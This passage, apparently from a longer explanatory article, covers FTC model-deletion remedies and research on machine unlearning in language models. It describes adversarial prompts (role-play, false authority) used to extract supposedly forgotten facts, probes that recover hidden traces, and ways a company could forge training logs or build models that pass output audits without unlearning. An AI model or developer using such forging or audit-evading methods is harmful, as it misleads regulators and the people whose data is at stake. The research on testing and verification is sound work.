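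By the end of 2023 the FTC had used the remedy in three more settlements, with WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, the education company Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The Rite Aid case extended the original reasoning by also using deletion to take a harmful system out of use. The FTC's main complaint was that the company had used face recognition carelessly in hundreds of stores, where false matches led staff to treat innocent customers as suspected shoplifters. The company still had to delete customers' photos and any models derived from them.

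The FTC has since become more reluctant. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had broken its privacy promises by giving another company access to nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, without limiting their use. The recipient, an AI company called Clarifai, used the data to train face recognition models. Clarifai's founder had asked for the photos in 2014, when some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

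The facts resemble those in the Everalbum case, but the settlement only bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It does not require anyone to delete data or models, and it imposes no fine. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of any wrongdoing.

Clarifai deleted the material anyway, nearly 12 years after asking for the photos. On April 7 it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, according to a document Reuters saw. On April 16 it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticized the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them.

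On the day the FTC announced the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", the legal news service MLex reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). He said that all options were still available, but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". The FTC had also required no deletion in a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy.

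DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the federal government, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC canceled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying that the original complaint had not described a real violation of the law. This reasoning would not obviously apply to Everalbum, because that case was based on false statements to consumers, and the FTC still pursues that kind of deception. The Everalbum order runs until at least 2041 unless the FTC changes it.

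### Arguments for and against deletion

The main argument for the remedy is that companies should not profit from breaking the law. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, another FTC commissioner, applied this to both illegally collected data and any algorithm developed with it. If a company has to delete only the data, it keeps most of what it wanted, because a trained model works without its training examples. A company that expects to keep the model therefore has little reason to ask for permission first.

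Deletion would deter companies much better if it came early or together with a fine. Disgorgement usually means handing over profits, but a company that deletes a model keeps whatever the model has already earned. If a model earns $10 million a year and a regulator orders its deletion after three years, without a fine, the company keeps $30 million. It loses only future earnings, and it can limit that loss by preparing a replacement, as Paravision did. Models also go out of date quickly, so a model may be worth little by the time a regulator acts.

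Deleting a model can also be out of proportion to the offense. The wording used for Everalbum covers any model the company developed even "in part" with the data. Taken literally, that wording would require deleting a whole model because of a single photo among a billion, although removing the photo would hardly change the model. Slaughter based the FTC's authority on its power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation, and deletion in such a case would be hard to defend by that standard. It was easier to justify for Everalbum, since the company had used millions of its users' faces to build the product. Deletion may also harm customers who rely on the model and did nothing wrong.

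Another weakness is that an order may not cover every company that makes or uses a model. Everalbum's order applied to the company and to people acting with it, but its deletion section does not mention business customers who might already have had copies of the software. In the OkCupid case, the FTC acted against the company that supplied the photos, but the settlement did not cover Clarifai, which trained models on them. An order to delete models would have achieved little unless it also covered Clarifai.

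If unlearning were reliable, a regulator could order a company to remove the influence of the unlawful data instead of deleting the whole model, and perhaps fine it to take away the profit. But the regulator would need some way to check that the influence was gone.

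## Testing whether language models have forgotten

Checking that data's influence is gone is especially hard for large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. Full retraining would remove the doubt, but it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 37 specialists in machine learning, law and policy. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 with an extension, so a developer could hardly retrain for each one. A developer also can't add SISA to a finished model.

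The forget set is also harder to identify for a language model. A deletion request to a shop covers the records attached to one account, but nobody sorts a language model's training text by person. Someone's address might appear in a news story, a court record and several copies of a forum post. If the developer misses one of these, even a fully retrained model can learn the address.

### How the methods work

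Most methods for language models are therefore approximate. The usual approach is fine-tuning, or training the existing model a little further. The developer uses the forget set to make certain answers less likely, and a "retain set" of other examples to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary training update on the forget set, to w → w + η∇L, so that the loss increases. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the original answer. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the method has no natural stopping point and can wreck the model. In tests in *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026), gradient ascent on 400 questions reduced a small model's score on everything else to zero, while a fully retrained model scored 0.59.

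Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this by pushing less hard as an answer becomes less likely. It minimizes

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the answer and β is a positive constant. Once p is far below p₀, this loss is almost flat and the updates become very small. Developers usually add the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so that the model gets worse at one set of answers while practicing the other.

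### The Microsoft and Massachusetts study

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared six methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta with about 3 billion parameters. The facts to forget came from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, researchers know exactly where the model learned about them, and need little computing power to train a comparison model that never did.

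The team first fine-tuned Llama on all 200 authors, then used each method to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). It scored the results by forget quality, which measures how closely the unlearned model resembles one trained only on the remaining authors. For each question about a forgotten author, the team calculated the ratio between the probabilities each model gives to some wrong answers and to the correct one. It then compared the two models' sets of ratios with a standard statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Forget quality is the test's p-value, and a value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference.

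In the two-author version, which has 40 questions, a score of 0.919 means that the number of questions with a ratio below any given cutoff differs by at most 5 between the two models. If the largest difference is 9, the score is 0.266. With so few questions, the test can easily miss a real difference. It also uses only the probabilities of prepared answers, not what the model writes.

The team then questioned four of the unlearned models about the two forgotten authors in eight ways, such as role-play, rephrasing and false claims of authority. Another model wrote the questions and revised those that failed. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the team counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

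| Method | What it does | Forget quality (2 / 10 / 20 authors) | Leak rate (2 authors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Makes the original answers less likely | 0.919 / 0.965 / 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | Simpler NPO, without the comparison to the original model | 0.999 / 0.924 / 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Also trains the model on plausible alternative answers | 0.919 / 0.988 / 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Disrupts the model's internal states on the forget set | 0.765 / 0.466 / 0.581 | 84.3% |
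| SPUL | Adds a learned prompt and leaves the model unchanged | 0.266 / 0.006 / 0.001 | Not tested |
| ICUL | Adds examples with a wrong answer to the prompt | 0.405 / 0.088 / 0.006 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 on forget quality, but leaked nearly as often as the model that had unlearned nothing. Even the "direct" questions, which add little to the plain ones, produced leaks 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Multiple-choice questions produced the fewest, at 45% to 70%. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research blog post on the study, distinguishes information that only looks forgotten from information that is hard to recover.

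Some of these leaks are real. In one, the NPO model exactly reproduced a 27-word answer about an invented author's parents, which it could not have done by guessing. But the leak rates are probably too high. In the paper's main example of a leak, the SimNPO model correctly said that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the surname. One of the researchers checked ten of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted made-up answers as leaks. One of these answers said the author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer.

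The study gives no leak rate for a model never trained on the two authors, and that rate might be well above zero. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues retrained a smaller Llama model without the same two authors. Its answers still overlapped with the correct ones by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because a question contains much of the wording of its answer. The Microsoft judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with this measure of overlap, so a threshold of 0.2 may have counted many answers as leaks even though nobody could learn anything from them.

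The team also asked the original questions in seven other languages, and 2.95% of answers leaked. It scored these answers by word overlap instead of using the judge. Word overlap may miss correct answers written in another language, so the two rates aren't comparable. All the leak tests used one small model and 40 questions about made-up people. Facts about a real person may be harder to remove, since they can appear in many documents.

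### Traces in the model's internal states

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A final step, the decoder, turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next word, then converts the scores into probabilities. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue that unlearning often changes only the decoder's output.

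The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give two words the same probabilities as scores of 5 and 4. If a hidden state stores a fact in a way that raises every word's score equally, the fact has no effect on the output, but a different decoder could still read it. More generally, let μ be the strength of the signal that stores the fact, and ε the decoder's sensitivity to that signal. Under some simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that the output reveals at most ε² · Var(μ) about the fact. The amount of information in the hidden state doesn't depend on ε, so it can be large even when the output reveals nothing.

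This proves only that hidden traces are possible. To look for them, the team trained new decoders, called probes, on the hidden states at each layer of several unlearned models. Each probe was trained on 80% of the forget set and tested on the rest. One question, based on a BBC news story, asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The model answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO and 2000 after unlearning with SimNPO. In both cases, a probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. The team found similar traces with most methods on TOFU, on news articles and on a benchmark of hazardous biology.

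A probe can learn some things by itself, particularly if its training questions concern the same people as its test questions. But a separate experiment also suggests that the information had survived. The team fine-tuned the unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten news articles and measured how well they could reproduce the articles word for word. The NPO model's score rose from 0.3 to 41.5, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. So little training is unlikely to have taught the model that much from scratch.

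The team's own method, PARS, trains the model to defeat the probes. It reduced the score after this retraining to 26.8, still far from zero. The paper's introduction calls PARS's forgetting on TOFU "perfect", but its results table gives a leakage score of 13.0, compared with 15.6 for the next best method and 26.7 without unlearning.

Probing and fine-tuning both require access to the model's parameters, so a chatbot's ordinary users can't do either unless the parameters are public, as Llama's are.

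### The case for better methods

Researchers who build unlearning methods can reply that these are the failings of particular methods, and that better ones will leak less. BLADE is a good example, although its paper isn't a response to the Microsoft study. It alternates between three training steps that repair the model's other knowledge and one small step of forgetting. The forgetting step makes the model less certain of each word in the forget set, by minimizing the average of

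max(0, 0.7 · log V − H),

where V is the number of words and word fragments that the model can choose from and H is its uncertainty (entropy) about the next one. The largest possible value of H is log V. Once H reaches 70% of that, the loss is zero and BLADE leaves the word alone. If the model's other answers get worse than a set limit, BLADE gives more weight to protecting them.

On TOFU, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, BLADE scored 0.80 to 0.81 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained knowledge, while the best competing method, PDU, scored 0.69 to 0.80. An AI judge found almost no leakage. BLADE also resisted two standard prompts for getting around a model's restrictions better than any other method, though this test was much milder than the Microsoft team's. With the 3-billion-parameter model that the Microsoft team used, PDU did slightly better than BLADE when forgetting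 10 or 20 authors.

PDU also did better on news articles after one deletion request, scoring 0.58 to BLADE's 0.54. After a second request, PDU's score fell to 0.02, while BLADE's stayed above 0.52 through four requests. The difference matters in practice because deletion requests keep arriving. BLADE's main weakness is that it holds up less well if someone fine-tunes the model on the forgotten data again.

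However, a fully retrained model scored only 0.66 to 0.68 on the same TOFU measure. BLADE beats full retraining because the score rises as the forgotten answers become less likely. After BLADE removed two authors, the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.002, compared with 0.166 for the retrained model. This may suit a developer who wants to stop a model from repeating something, but it goes too far if the aim is to resemble a model that never saw the data. The model's unusual uncertainty about a person might also reveal that the person had asked for deletion.

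BLADE also puts all its changes into a small set of added parameters. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a developer can switch these parameters off and get the original model back. But when someone has asked a company to delete their data, the company still has a model trained on it unless it destroys the original.

### Why inspecting a model cannot prove deletion

Even if a method passed all these tests, that would not prove that a company had deleted anything. Different datasets can produce the same parameters, and Thudi and colleagues show how a company could exploit this.

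Training usually averages over a batch of examples at each step. If a simple model moves towards the average of each batch, a batch containing the numbers 2 and 6 moves it towards 4. If the owner of the 6 asks for deletion, the company can claim that the batch contained 3 and 5, which have the same average and so give the same update. If it does this for every batch that included the 6, it has a plausible history in which the model never saw that number, even though the model hasn't changed. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

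In a real network, a replacement batch has to match the original's effect on every parameter, at least approximately. This is easier with larger batches, which tend to have similar effects: if the updates from single examples have variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. The team tested this on a small network trained to read handwritten digits. For each step that had used a particular image, they tried random batches without that image and kept the closest match. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting parameters differed from the originals by only about 0.000001. An auditor has to allow for some error, because the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware.

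A company could meet some definitions of approximate unlearning without doing anything, because the original model may already qualify if training without the deleted data could have produced it. A training log doesn't prove that the company retrained the model from scratch, because the company can forge the log. The company has to show that it ran a suitable procedure, in a way that an outside auditor can check. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which produces evidence that a particular program ran on particular data.

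The experiment was small, and the team says stricter checks might catch this particular forgery. A forger also has to choose batches, whereas honest training draws them at random. Forging would presumably be much harder if a company had to commit to a random order before retraining and the auditor could check it. But that is a check on the procedure, so it supports the paper's conclusion.

Tests for leakage are still useful, mainly for catching failures. If a model outputs a private 27-word passage after its developer claims to have removed it, either the method failed or the developer missed a copy. If the passage doesn't appear, the model may have lost it, or the tester may not have used the right prompt. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that a company could also cheat by building models that pass tests of their outputs without unlearning the data.

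*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes adding a signal that auditors can check. The paper tested eleven existing methods and found that none combined good forgetting, preserved knowledge, resistance to membership inference and evidence that a user could verify. Its method trains the model to respond to forgotten and retained examples in measurably different ways, and hides the difference from ordinary users. The signal might show that the company processed a request. But the company adds the signal itself, after unlearning, so it is hard to see how it could prove that the data's influence is gone.

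Checking the procedure would not be enough for most current language models either. An auditor might confirm that a company ran NPO correctly, but NPO is not guaranteed to remove anything. A convincing audit needs both a procedure that provably works and evidence that the company followed it.

### What privacy law asks for

Bogen and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from using "unlearning" for two different aims, removal and suppression, and they argue that neither can replace the other. Removal is unlearning in its original sense, while suppression means that the model, or a filter around it, doesn't output certain things. Most unlearning methods for language models only suppress.

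If a law requires a company to remove someone's data from its model, suppressing the information in the model's output probably won't comply, because the information may still be in the parameters. But removing the data doesn't guarantee that the model will never output it. A model retrained without a certain phone number might still produce it, because it learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Similarly, if a user gives a retrained model a few public facts about someone and asks about their health, the model may infer the correct answer from what it learned about similar people.

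Whether removal or suppression matters more depends on the complaint. Removal may be enough for someone who objects that a company used their data without consent, even if the model can still make guesses about them. Suppression matters more to someone who wants a chatbot to stop repeating their address. The law has accepted suppression before. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to hide certain links in its search results from searchers in the EU, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information. Suppression can conflict with erasure, though, because a filter that blocks someone's phone number may need to store the number.

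Whether the GDPR's right to erasure covers trained models is still unsettled. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full compliance. They expect regulators to ask whether a company made a reasonable effort, and to judge that partly by how hard it is to extract the information afterwards. By that standard, leak tests like the Microsoft team's would be useful evidence even though they can't prove deletion.

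*Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), a law review article, proposes matching the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning in milder cases to deleting the whole model in serious ones. It recommends that companies use exact methods, or methods with a proven guarantee, for legally significant requests, and filters for everyday safety. The stronger methods would leave a record that an auditor could check, but developers don't yet have a practical way to apply them to most of the text that large language models learn from.
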